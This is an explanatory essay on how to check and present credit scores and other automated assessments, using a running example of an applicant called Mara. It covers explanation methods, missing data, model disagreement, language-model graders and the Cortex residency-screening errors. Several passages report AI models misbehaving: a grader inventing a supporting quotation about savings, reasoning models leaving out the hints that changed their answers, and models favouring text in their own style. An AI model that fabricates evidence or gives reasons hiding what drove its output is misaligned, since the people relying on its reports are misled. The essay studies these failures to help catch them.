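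The methods can disagree without any of them being broken, because they don't all measure the same thing. LIME estimates how the score changes near Mara's file, while Shapley values divide the difference between her score and a reference score among the inputs. Mara will receive only a short list of reasons, and nobody will tell her that another method would have produced a different list.

In a separate survey of data scientists by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about resolving disagreements came from people who either relied on arbitrary habits, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no solution. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make the lists more consistent, but the methods could still agree on a wrong answer.

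Newer work has found that even a single method can give different explanations for the same score. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same cases, with a fresh sample of 100 past customers each time. In a bad case, a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. The results were more stable on a smaller German credit dataset, where the usual leading factor came first in about 96% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

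The bank could get the same answer every time by fixing the sample, but the sample might be a poor one. Hwang and colleagues tested a common shortcut that condenses the past customers into a few typical profiles. The results varied much less between runs, but on the large credit dataset the top three factors differed substantially from those based on the full training data in at least 78% of comparisons. Using a larger sample is safer, though it takes longer to compute. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs. That makes sense for a validator, but Mara would learn more from a letter that names only the factors that consistently rank highest.

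Design choices that seem harmless can also affect an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier research had found SHAP sensitive to how developers represent an input, for instance as an exact number or as a band.

The methods still do better than picking factors at random. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested six models that predict how companies ship goods. Deleting the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest moved the predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points, and deleting LIME's top five moved them by 17.9, compared with 5.9 for five random inputs. Both methods had clearly found inputs that the models used, but these figures are averages over many shipments. A method can find the right five inputs overall and still put the wrong one first for a particular case.

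Explanations may also be less faithful to the model when its score is wrong. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that faithfulness tended to be lower for cases on which the consensus among models was wrong, especially with LIME. This would be a problem for a loan officer who reads the explanation to find out whether the score is mistaken. People can also deliberately design explanations to misrepresent a model, so an auditor needs access to the model as well as its explanations.

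### Checks before release

The bank should test its explanations on a few hundred past refusals before it sends any to applicants. It can start by changing the factor that each explanation cites and scoring the file again. With the extra rule in place, Mara's explanation gives enquiries a contribution of −42. Replacing her enquiries with the average applicant's raises her score by 54, from 536 to 590. Giving the average applicant Mara's enquiries lowers the average applicant's score by 30. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so the explanation passes, although a tester who expected a single change to move the score by exactly 42 points would have wrongly rejected it.

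He should change overlapping inputs together, for the reasons given above, and change the factors that the explanation leaves out. If changing an omitted factor moves the score more than changing the cited one does, the letter may give the wrong reason. To test a counterfactual, he can enter the file with the proposed changes into the live system and see whether it is approved, since a separate rule, such as a minimum income, may still block it.

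Next, the bank can rerun the explanations with other random seeds and with both of the baselines that the American commentary describes, and count how often the leading reason changes. It can also retrain the model to see how much the explanations depend on the training run. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) did this with 100 models of credit-card default and compared their rankings. If two factors keep swapping places, the letter should name both and not call either the main one. If the leading reason changes for a third of applicants, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the bank has to choose one baseline, write down why, and use it for everyone, rather than choosing one for each applicant after seeing the results.

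The bank can also compare the complex model's reasons with those from a readable model trained on the same files, such as a scorecard or an explainable boosting machine, using the same baseline for both. The tester can first read the files where the leading reasons differ. A difference is not necessarily an error, because the two models may rely on different patterns. If the leading reason for Mara's score is enquiries in the readable model but the age of her phone contract in the complex one, the tester should find out whether the contract's age belongs in a credit score.

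## Showing missing data and uncertainty

A loan officer can receive a faithful explanation of a score based partly on a guess. If the age of Mara's oldest account is missing from her file, the software may fill in a typical value, add up the points and list the reasons, and nothing on the officer's screen will look unusual.

### What one number can hide

A missing input is one of several weaknesses that the score itself doesn't reveal. The bank has to look for each in a different way:

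| Weakness | How the bank detects it | What the officer should see |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing for this person | Log of empty fields and of every value the software fills in | Which input is missing, and which scores are possible |
| An input is old or wrong | Date of each entry; comparison with a second source or the applicant's papers | Date and source of the inputs that matter most |
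| The training data contain few similar cases | Count of similar past borrowers | That count, and how many of them defaulted |
| Equally good models disagree | Retraining the model many times | Share of the models that would approve |
| The target only stands in for what the bank cares about | Comparison of the target with other outcomes in a sample of files | The exact event that the score predicts |

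Inputs can be old even where the rules require fresh ones. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to score prisoners' risk of reoffending, and 23 of its 43 inputs can change during a sentence. Staff are supposed to assess every prisoner every six months, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports longer gaps in most prisoners' records. Showing the date of the last assessment would warn the reader that the score may leave out recent progress. If Mara's missed payment belonged to another customer, a date wouldn't reveal the mistake. The entry would look recent and complete, so the officer would have to ask her about it.

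A risk estimate based on few similar cases is unreliable, even if it looks precise. Suppose the files contain 40 past borrowers much like Mara, of whom three defaulted. That is 7.5%, close to the 7.4% that her 560 points imply. But with only 40 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 20%, a range that includes the 3.8% risk at the bank's cut-off of 580 points. With 300 defaults among 4,000 similar borrowers, the plausible range would shrink to roughly 7% to 8%.

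No calculation on the model's output will reveal a poor target. Singh and Castillo note that even a return to prison doesn't always mean that someone reoffended, because people sometimes go back to serve a sentence for an older crime. A poor target affects every score equally, so a warning on individual files would be pointless. The bank should label the number "chance of falling three months behind within two years" and avoid using the word "risk" on its own.

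### A missing account age

Suppose the credit agency can't supply the age of Mara's oldest account. Her other three criteria give her 450 points. If the software fills in the average of 125, she gets 575 and the bank refuses her because she is five points short. But account age can be worth from 60 to 160 points, so her score lies between 510 and 610. At 510, the odds of repayment are 50 ÷ 2^4.5, or 2.2 to 1, which is a default risk of about 31%. At 610, they are 71 to 1, and the risk is about 1.4%.

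Silently filling in the average is the worst response, and the errors it causes can be easy to miss. Suppose 10% of applicants earn 60 points for account age, 30% earn 110, 40% earn 135 and 20% earn 160. The average is 125, which nobody earns. Added to Mara's other points, the 135 or 160 that 60% of applicants earn would get her the loan, but the average gets her refused. She may also differ from the average applicant, since newcomers are more likely to have gaps in their files. *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) points out that filling a gap relies on the implicit assumption that the method of filling is right. Some tree-based models send the case down a default branch instead of inserting a value, so the bank may find no invented number to inspect.

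A flag reading "account age estimated" is more honest, but it doesn't show the officer whether the estimate matters. The true score could be 35 points higher or 65 lower, and showing the range of 510 to 610 makes clear that the missing value decides the case. An even more helpful message would be "passes if the oldest account is more than three years old", because Mara needs 130 points and an account older than three years earns 135. The officer could then ask her for a bank statement.

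Withholding the score until the statement arrives stops the officer from fixing on 575. It also delays the decision and would be unfair to people who can't get the document. The bank should therefore withhold a score only when the range crosses the cut-off and the officer can realistically obtain the data. An applicant with 410 points from the other criteria would score between 470 and 570, so the missing account age can't change the result. If nobody can establish Mara's account age, the officer should see the range and rely on other evidence, such as the letter from her former bank.

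The screen should also distinguish an account of unknown age from having no account. Having no account is known information about a person, and SCHUFA's scorecard gives 18 points to people without a bank contract.

Research on charts supports showing where data is missing, although reading a chart is a different task from reading a score. *Visualization of missing data* (2024), a survey of that research, reports that people may not notice missing data when a default value replaces it. In another study it covers, displaying the missing values encouraged people to think about data quality and made their decisions more consistent. People preferred an empty space with an explanation, and were most confident in their decisions when shown one.

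### Conformal prediction

The range of 510 to 610 was easy to calculate because the scorecard has a known minimum and maximum for each criterion. Conformal prediction can produce a range, or a set of possible outcomes, for any model. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a common version. With Mara's account age known and her risk back at 7.4%, the bank could apply it like this:

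1. The developers set aside 999 past loans that they did not use to train the model.
2. For each loan, they take the probability that the model gave to what actually happened and subtract it from 1. A borrower with a 5% risk gets 0.05 if he repaid and 0.95 if he defaulted.
3. They sort these values and take the 900th smallest, because they want to be right 90% of the time and there are 1,000 cases including the new one. Suppose it is 0.11.
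4. For Mara, they keep every outcome with a value of 0.11 or less. Repayment has a value of 0.074 and stays. Default has 0.926 and drops out.

If Mara comes from the same population as the 999 borrowers, the value for her true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. For *n* loans set aside and an accepted error rate α, the general rule is:

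threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest value

P(the set contains the true outcome) ≥ 1 − α

Mara's set contains only "repays", but the 90% guarantee is an average over all applicants, not an assurance about her. In this example, a set can include "default" only if the model's estimate of the risk is 89% or more. If no estimate is that high, the sets miss every default and are still right 90% of the time, because so few people default. The set also doesn't help the bank decide whether to lend, since the bank turns people down at a risk far below 50%.

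The method is more useful for quantities. If the bank estimates Mara's living costs at €1,900 a month, and the 900th smallest error among 999 past estimates was €350, it can show the officer a range of €1,550 to €2,250. Such ranges should be right at least 90% of the time overall, but they may be right far more often for people with long histories and far less often for newcomers. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes wrongly call such results "personalized". The developers can run the steps separately for newcomers if the files contain enough of them. The 90% guarantee also no longer holds if new applicants differ from past ones, for example after a recession.

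Some versions widen the range for unusual cases, which helps when there are few similar borrowers. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) tested one on data about the quality of language models. The more the researchers scrambled the inputs, the wider the ranges became, as they should.

Early experiments suggested that people can use such sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. A follow-up with 600 participants, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), found that the benefit was uneven. In one task, participants guessed people's occupations from photographs. When the researchers adjusted the sets to contain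 the right answer equally often for each age group, the odds of a correct guess rose by 37% for pictures of younger people but fell by 9% for pictures of older people. The fall could be due to chance, but across all three tasks the adjustment made the benefits more unequal. The model needed longer lists to be right as often about the harder group, and these helped participants less.

### Models that disagree

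The bank's developers could have built another model that is just as accurate overall and gives Mara a different score. This is predictive multiplicity. It arises because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. It can be widespread: in one American college's admissions, two similar models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

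Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend measuring it by retraining. The developers train the model many times, varying its settings and drawing a new random sample of the old files each time, in which a file may appear more than once. They keep the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one and count how each would decide Mara's case:

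conflict ratio = number of models in the minority ÷ number of models

If 130 of 200 models reject an applicant and 70 approve her, the ratio of the minority to all the models is 0.35. It is 0 when all the models give the same result and 0.5 when they split evenly.

Changing only a model's settings isn't enough to reveal which cases are ambiguous. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which, for half the cases, either answer was equally likely to be right. Training 10,000 models with different settings on the same files missed much of this ambiguity, while training 200 models on resampled files found most of it. A bank can therefore check for ambiguity without training thousands of models.

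But the result depends on which models count as "nearly as accurate". In a test on American employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models whose accuracy was up to ten percentage points below the best, which was about 78%. A model that is right about 68% of the time is worse, and its disagreement is weak evidence about whether Mara's score is arbitrary. A bank should use a much smaller margin, such as one point, and record the margin it chose.

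Singh and Castillo used a margin of about that size when they built 78 readable models as possible replacements for RisCanvi. The models weighted the inputs quite differently, yet all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, and most disagreements were close to the cut-off. The choice of model therefore made no difference for most people, but it could for those near the cut-off, like Mara. Singh and Castillo also required the models to have similar error rates across groups and to lower the score when a prisoner made progress. These requirements may have made the models agree more often than unrestricted models would.

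A score can be unreliable even when all the models agree. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) gives the example of ten university admissions models that agree on an applicant even though a nearly identical applicant would get the opposite result. The developers should therefore repeat the count with small changes to the file, such as adding a month to the account age.

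When models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. In their test, this rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, against 43.0% for ordinary readable models. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, against 17.0%. They defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A bank has less reason to adopt it, because one over-optimistic model out of 200 would be enough to approve a loan.

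### Leaving uncertain cases to people

The system can also abstain, giving no score and sending the case to a person. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that people review cases with a high conflict ratio. The system could also abstain when a missing input makes the range cross the cut-off, or when the bank has hardly any similar files.

Abstaining adds to officers' work. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a month, and an officer needs ten minutes for a file with a score and 40 minutes for one without. Scoring every file takes 167 hours. If the system abstains on 15% of files, the work takes 242 hours, or 45% more. If it abstained on every file with any disagreement between models, and the disagreement rate were 30%, as it was among Singh and Castillo's models, the work would take 317 hours. Unless the bank hires more officers, its staff will rush decisions on the files that most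 need attention.

The extra time is worthwhile only if the officer can find information the model didn't have. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which showing the system's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases on which its confidence was low. A missing bank statement is a good reason for the system to abstain, because the officer can ask for it. If 200 models give conflicting results for a complete and ordinary file, the officer may find nothing more. The bank should also check who has to wait. If the system abstains mostly on newcomers, they will get slower decisions even if the decisions are fair.

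### How people use what they see

Confidence labels influence people's decisions. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications with advice from an AI system. When the advice was right, people's odds of deciding correctly were almost three times higher if the system reported high confidence. So a low-confidence label may lead an officer to reject good advice. But everyone saw a confidence label, so the analysis can't show whether people would have done better without one.

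People can also learn to correct misleading confidence levels. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI system was right, using only its stated confidence. Among participants with an overconfident system, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten of 50. Participants did much worse when high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, and 44% of that group hardly learned at all. Everyone found out immediately after each round whether they had been right. Mara's loan officer waits up to two years to see whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether the people she refuses would have repaid, so she can't be expected to learn from experience how to correct a badly calibrated score.

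One objection to all these displays is that busy people will ignore them. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) claims that readers tend to remember the main number and forget how uncertain it is. It suggests plotting individual results without the average, so that readers have no single number to remember.

The experiments only partly support this objection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. The certainty level itself had a real but small effect. When it was low, people's confidence fell from about 5.9 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding uncertainty information to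 a forecast also made users less confident. Their confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task, so lowering it wasn't obviously good or bad.

The greater danger may be that people react to a caveat without getting better at spotting mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites a finding that hedged wording made people accept fewer AI answers but did not make them more accurate. If every file at the bank says "this score may be wrong", the officer may trust good and bad scores alike a little less. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which showing confidence levels helped people trust a model about as much as it deserved, but wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made with it.

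The same paper reports better decisions after its researchers adjusted a calibrated model's probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh gains and losses. This is risky for a bank. Prospect theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, so to compensate, the software might show the officer 5% when the model's estimate is 7%. She would then not see the bank's best estimate, and she couldn't explain the number honestly to Mara.

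It seems better to show fewer warnings and make each one specific. The bank can omit a missing-data notice when no possible value would change the decision, and otherwise tell the officer what to ask for. The same rule can apply to facts that the model doesn't use. On Mara's file, the bank might note that the score leaves out her salary and her credit history abroad.

There is some evidence that staff use such facts, but it doesn't show that a notice would make them do so more often. Lee and colleagues cite a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers seem to have chosen about two thirds of their interventions using information that the algorithm lacked. They also cite a study of a child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk. A notice might also encourage officers to act on hunches. The bank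 can guard against this by asking officers who rely on an outside fact to name the document that supports it, such as Mara's payslips.

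## Checking scores that a language model gives to documents

A scorecard can't process Mara's payslips or the letter from her former bank, but an organisation can now have a language model read them instead of a person. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can also grade essays, CVs, call transcripts and grant applications. It usually gives a quality score with a fluent paragraph of reasons, which people can easily mistake for an account of how the model reached the score.

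### From rubric to grade

Suppose the bank asks applicants with short credit histories to write a letter about their finances, and a language model rates it. The software combines an instruction to grade the letter from 1 to 5, a rubric describing what each grade requires, and Mara's letter into one text. The model then calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. Where the grade belongs, it might give "4" a probability of 55%, "3" 35% and "5" 10%. The software either takes the most likely grade or draws one at random using these probabilities. If it draws at random, the same letter can get a 4 one time and a 3 the next. The software then adds the grade to the text, and the model continues the text with a rationale.

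When a language model grades a letter against a rubric, nobody has decided how many points a steady job is worth. The model computes the grade from the rubric and the letter, using billions of numbers it learned in training. Anything in the letter can therefore affect the grade, including its length and the writer's name.

If a language model writes a grade before its rationale, the rationale can't have caused the grade. For example, the model may write a rationale for a 4 that is already in the text. If the software had randomly selected a 3 instead, the model would probably have written an equally sensible defence of the 3. Developers often have the model write its reasons first. Those reasons can then influence the grade, but they may still omit the deciding factor.

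### What the written reasons leave out

Researchers can test a model's written reasons by changing one detail in the input, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention that detail. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They varied the signs of race and gender in job applications and asked several models whether to interview the candidate. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The candidate's college could be enough of a clue to produce this bias. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal it.

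In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not essays or CVs, so the percentages may not hold for a model the bank would use today. The hiring study, which is closer to the bank's task, found the same kind of omission.

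A rationale is useful if it leads the loan officer to a sentence she can check. But if the bank reads a thousand rationales and none mentions nationality, it has learned very little about whether nationality affected the grades. It would learn more by grading altered copies, as it does when it tests explanations of its credit model. A tester can delete the sentence about Mara's job that the rationale cites as a strength, and any other passage that makes the same point, and see whether the grade changes.

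### Tying each grade to a passage

The bank can require evidence that a person can check, because it can't make the model report its own workings reliably. It splits the rubric into items and has the model grade the letter on each one separately. Before giving a grade, the model must copy out the passages that support it, or answer "no evidence found". Ordinary search software then checks that every quoted passage is in the letter and rejects the grade if one isn't. The bank repeats the process several times and shows the officer the spread of grades, with a link from each grade to the supporting passages in the letter.

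For Mara's letter, five runs might give this:

| Item | Passage the model quoted | Found in the letter? | Grades in five runs | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | "I have worked for the same firm since I moved here" | Yes | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Past borrowing | "I repaid a car loan at my old bank" | Yes | 4, 2, 4, 3, 4 | 4, with a range of 2 to 4 |
| Plan if income stops | "I keep three months' salary in savings", in one run only | No | none, none, 4, none, none | No evidence found |

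Mara never mentioned savings. The model made up the sentence in the third run, and the search caught it. If the bank had asked for a single overall grade, the invented savings could have raised that grade without anybody noticing.

"No evidence found" is different from a grade of 1, because Mara may well have savings that nobody asked her about. The bank can treat the item like a missing account age. Her other two grades add up to 8, so her total lies between 9 and 13. If the pass mark is 10, the officer needs to ask her about savings. The grades for past borrowing probably vary because the rubric doesn't specify whether a claim of repayment counts without proof. The developers should fix the wording, and in the meantime the letter from her old bank can settle that grade.

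The search proves that Mara wrote the words, but not that they are true. If she had written "I have never missed a payment", the quotation would pass even though her file shows a missed card payment. A quotation can also mislead by leaving out what follows. "I repaid a car loan" would pass even if the next words in the letter were "two years late", so the link should show the surrounding text. The bank can also ask the model for passages that count against each grade, since the officer won't otherwise know which ones it left out. Repeated runs won't catch every error, because a model that misreads the letter in the same way every time will produce five identical grades.

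### Wrong grades in medical residency selection

New American doctors apply for residency, their hospital training after medical school, through a service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). In July 2025 the AAMC began offering every programme on that service free access to Cortex, screening software from Thalamus. Cortex extracts grades from transcripts and converts them into percentiles. Programmes have good reason to want this, because medical schools use more than 40 grading scales. Excluding pass/fail schools, the share of students who get honours in a core clerkship (a hospital placement) ranges from 5% to 99.9% from school to school.

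Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), a statement of 6 October, confirmed that Cortex had displayed some of the extracted grades incorrectly. Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributed the errors to the software that reads text from images, which had performed poorly on low-quality or misaligned documents. The original transcripts were available in Cortex throughout. Thalamus counted 10 reported errors among more than 4,000 customer enquiries and put accuracy at over 99.3%.

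There could be far more wrong grades than the ten reported, because reviewers can only report errors they notice. The company says that faculty found the correct grade in the transcript in every reported case, but a reviewer who never opened the transcript would have had nothing to report. Although Thalamus expects reviewers to open the transcript, it advertised the analysis of grades "without manual review of a transcript" in an earlier method paper, and the AAMC promotes Cortex as cutting screening time by half on average.

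The 99.3% is also the software's accuracy after the repairs, not when reviewers first saw the wrong grades. If a transcript has seven grades and errors fall at random, about 5% of applicants would still have at least one wrong grade. The errors more likely cluster in schools whose transcripts scan badly, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some would have several wrong grades.

The magazine WIRED later investigated. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq of the WIRED report, doctors at a national meeting had noticed grades changing on the screen, and the company's chief executive attributed this to users clicking too fast. This explanation differs from bad scans, though there may have been two faults. A piece in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope*, which the law firm calls a study and Futurism calls an editorial, described "persistent errors" with the "potential" to harm applications.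 It adds to the evidence that the errors were real, but it doesn't show that they harmed anyone's application, and Thalamus said in October that there was no current evidence of any effect on interviews.

WIRED's report also followed Chad Markey, a medical student with good grades and at least ten published papers, who applied to 82 programmes and was repeatedly rejected. An autoimmune disease had forced him to take three leaves of absence, which his record listed as "voluntary". He suspected that Cortex had marked him down for them. He made a data access request under New Hampshire's privacy law, built a model from the company's patents and ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. His model gave much lower scores when leave was attributed to "personal reasons" than when the medical reason was described accurately.

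Markey tested his own reconstruction of Cortex, and a company may not run what its patent describes. His results therefore don't support Futurism's claim of compelling evidence about Cortex, or the law firm's stronger implication that Cortex rejected him. Thalamus denied scoring or ranking any applicants that season, and the AAMC also states that Thalamus doesn't use AI to score, filter or reject them. Five of the 82 programmes confirmed that they had not used Cortex, but it is unknown whether the other 77 did. When Markey emailed programmes directly, ten responded with offers, and he secured a place in psychiatry at Columbia. Some hospitals were evidently interested once they looked at him, but that doesn't show why they had passed him over before.

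The denials aren't conclusive either, because they come from the company and its partner. Ahmed, Krane and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Transforms Otolaryngology*, drawing on a panel of surgeons and AI developers, that programmes also build their own scorecards in Cortex. Reviewers do the scoring, so a misread grade could lower an applicant's score even if no algorithm ranks applicants.

A search for quoted passages would not have caught the wrong grades. If the software reads "Honors" as "Pass", a model will quote "Pass", and the search will find "Pass" in the same faulty text. The link therefore has to open an image of the original page. Applicants know their own grades, so they would be good at spotting such errors. Thalamus chose not to email all of them, to avoid "unnecessary panic", but promised a portal where, from the season starting in July 2026, they could check the extracted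 grades.

Cortex also reads personal statements and gives some applicants a badge for interest in an academic career. The company says the badge can be based on ambition that is only implied. A reviewer who sees the badge should also see the sentences it is based on, because she may interpret them differently.

### Length, order, phrasing and names

Even when a model receives perfect copies of the documents, it may reward qualities that aren't in the rubric. Length was an early example. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) padded answers with reworded repetitions. Two of the three models they tested rated the padded answer higher 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Newer models may do better still, but the bank can easily check by padding some old letters and scoring them again.

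The order in which a language model sees documents can affect which one it prefers. In David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), 22 models compared pairs of CVs and picked the one listed first 63.5% of the time. They also preferred female names, by 56.9% to 43.1%, although he had swapped the names between the CVs. When the models rated each CV alone, the gender gap became negligible. These results are a good reason to grade documents one at a time, or to run every comparison in both orders. Grading documents individually doesn't always remove bias, however, since Karvonen and Marks found bias in decisions about individual candidates too.

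The direction of the bias varies. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that match CVs to job descriptions and found that they favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases. The bank has to test the model and prompt it uses, because it can't assume which groups they will favour, and repeat the test when either changes. Removing names helps, but a college or a foreign employer can also indicate which group an applicant belongs to.

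A model may also give higher scores to text written in its own style. In a simulation of hiring for 24 occupations, *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that candidates who used the screening model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. If the bank's model has this bias, Mara could raise her score more by guessing which model it is and writing with it than by improving her finances.

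People who build these systems often haven't tested them for bias. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation* (2025) reviewed 12 studies. Nine mentioned bias, but only three accounted for demographic factors or examined their effect.

### Agreement with human raters

Half of those 12 studies compared the model's output with a ranking made by people. This is the usual test of a quality score, but the simplest way to report it, as the percentage of matching grades, can flatter a poor model. Suppose raters pass 90 of 100 letters and the model also passes 90. They agree on 82 passes and 2 fails, which makes 84%. But if the model had passed 90 letters at random, it would still have matched the raters on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

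κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For grades from 1 to 5, researchers often use a weighted version in which being two grades off counts four times as much as being one off. The bank also needs to know how well two human raters agree with each other. A kappa of 0.6 between the model and a human rater is poor if the human raters reach 0.9 with each other, but about as good as one can expect if they reach 0.6.

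Low agreement between software and a human reviewer doesn't show which is wrong. Hassan, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Manual Selection of Prospective Surgical Residents*, found only 7% agreement between the candidates that AI software selected for interview and those a programme director chose. The software may have chosen badly, or it may have found good candidates the director missed.

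High agreement between the model and human raters can be worse than low agreement, because it looks like success. If both give polished letters a point too many, their grades match and kappa is high, but the scores consistently disadvantage people who write in a second language. A model tuned to match past grades will tend to reproduce this kind of bias.

Adding a second model is a limited safeguard because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Thalamus ran the affected transcripts through three ChatGPT models and compared the results. It also checked these results against about 20,000 validation grades. This second test is more convincing if people had established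 those grades from the original pages.

Checking scores against an outside criterion can expose errors that human raters and models share. *Optimizing the Evaluation of Letters of Recommendation* reports that ChatGPT's scores for letters about medical residents closely matched human benchmarks and differed between residents with and without academic deficiencies. The second result is more informative, but the difference was uneven across the rubric. In the last section, the two groups averaged 2.58 and 2.55, a gap that chance could explain.

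The bank has no such criterion for how well a letter describes someone's finances, so it has to make one. Its staff can write pairs of letters that contain the same facts, one in polished prose and one in clumsy but clear sentences, and mix these with real letters. If both the raters and the model give the polished letters higher grades, their agreement on the real letters is no evidence that the grades are right.

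## Fitting the score into the reviewer's work

By the time Mara's application reaches the loan officer, the bank may have a credit score of 560, a range for any missing data and several grades for her letter. These help only if the officer uses them well. Researchers have watched admissions officers, social workers and judges work with scores, and the results differ widely between workplaces.

### Two scores for the same applicant

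After a highly selective American university made admission tests optional, it had to replace its scoring tool, which relied heavily on test results. The new scores were meant to help admissions officers decide what to read first and avoid overlooking strong applicants. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted whom the university would admit. They used the same method and inputs for both, but trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, yet on a scale of 1 to 10 they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, an example of predictive multiplicity. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

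This design avoids the ethical problem of knowingly showing officers a worse score than an applicant deserves, because nobody knew which of the two scores was better.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with their higher score and 4.0% of those shown with their lower one. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, 95% interval from about −0.23 to 1.07). The effect also did not grow consistently as the two scores moved further apart.

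The officers were evidently not following the scores closely. But the upper end of the interval is still a concern, because one extra percentage point on a rate of 4% would mean a quarter more admissions.

The experiment also doesn't show why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have ignored the scores, or taken them seriously but given little weight to a difference of a point or two. Admission rates rose steadily with the score. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores mattered, but it is weak evidence because the models had learned to predict these decisions. Because every applicant had a score, the experiment also can't show what officers would have done without one.

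Most importantly for Mara, the score in the experiment had no threshold and did not admit or eliminate anyone automatically, whereas a score below 580 at her bank triggers a recommendation to refuse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about officers who have to argue against a recommendation.

### Social workers and wrong scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to score reports of child abuse and neglect since August 2016. Hotline staff see a number from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. The software labels the highest-risk reports "mandatory", but staff can decline to investigate them if a supervisor approves.

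For a time the software calculated some inputs wrongly, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the others, so staff had apparently noticed real problems.

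These mistakes were unusually easy to catch because staff had heard the call and could open the records that the software had misread. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would check as carefully. If a model makes a bad prediction from correct inputs, staff can't find the error by checking those inputs against the records.

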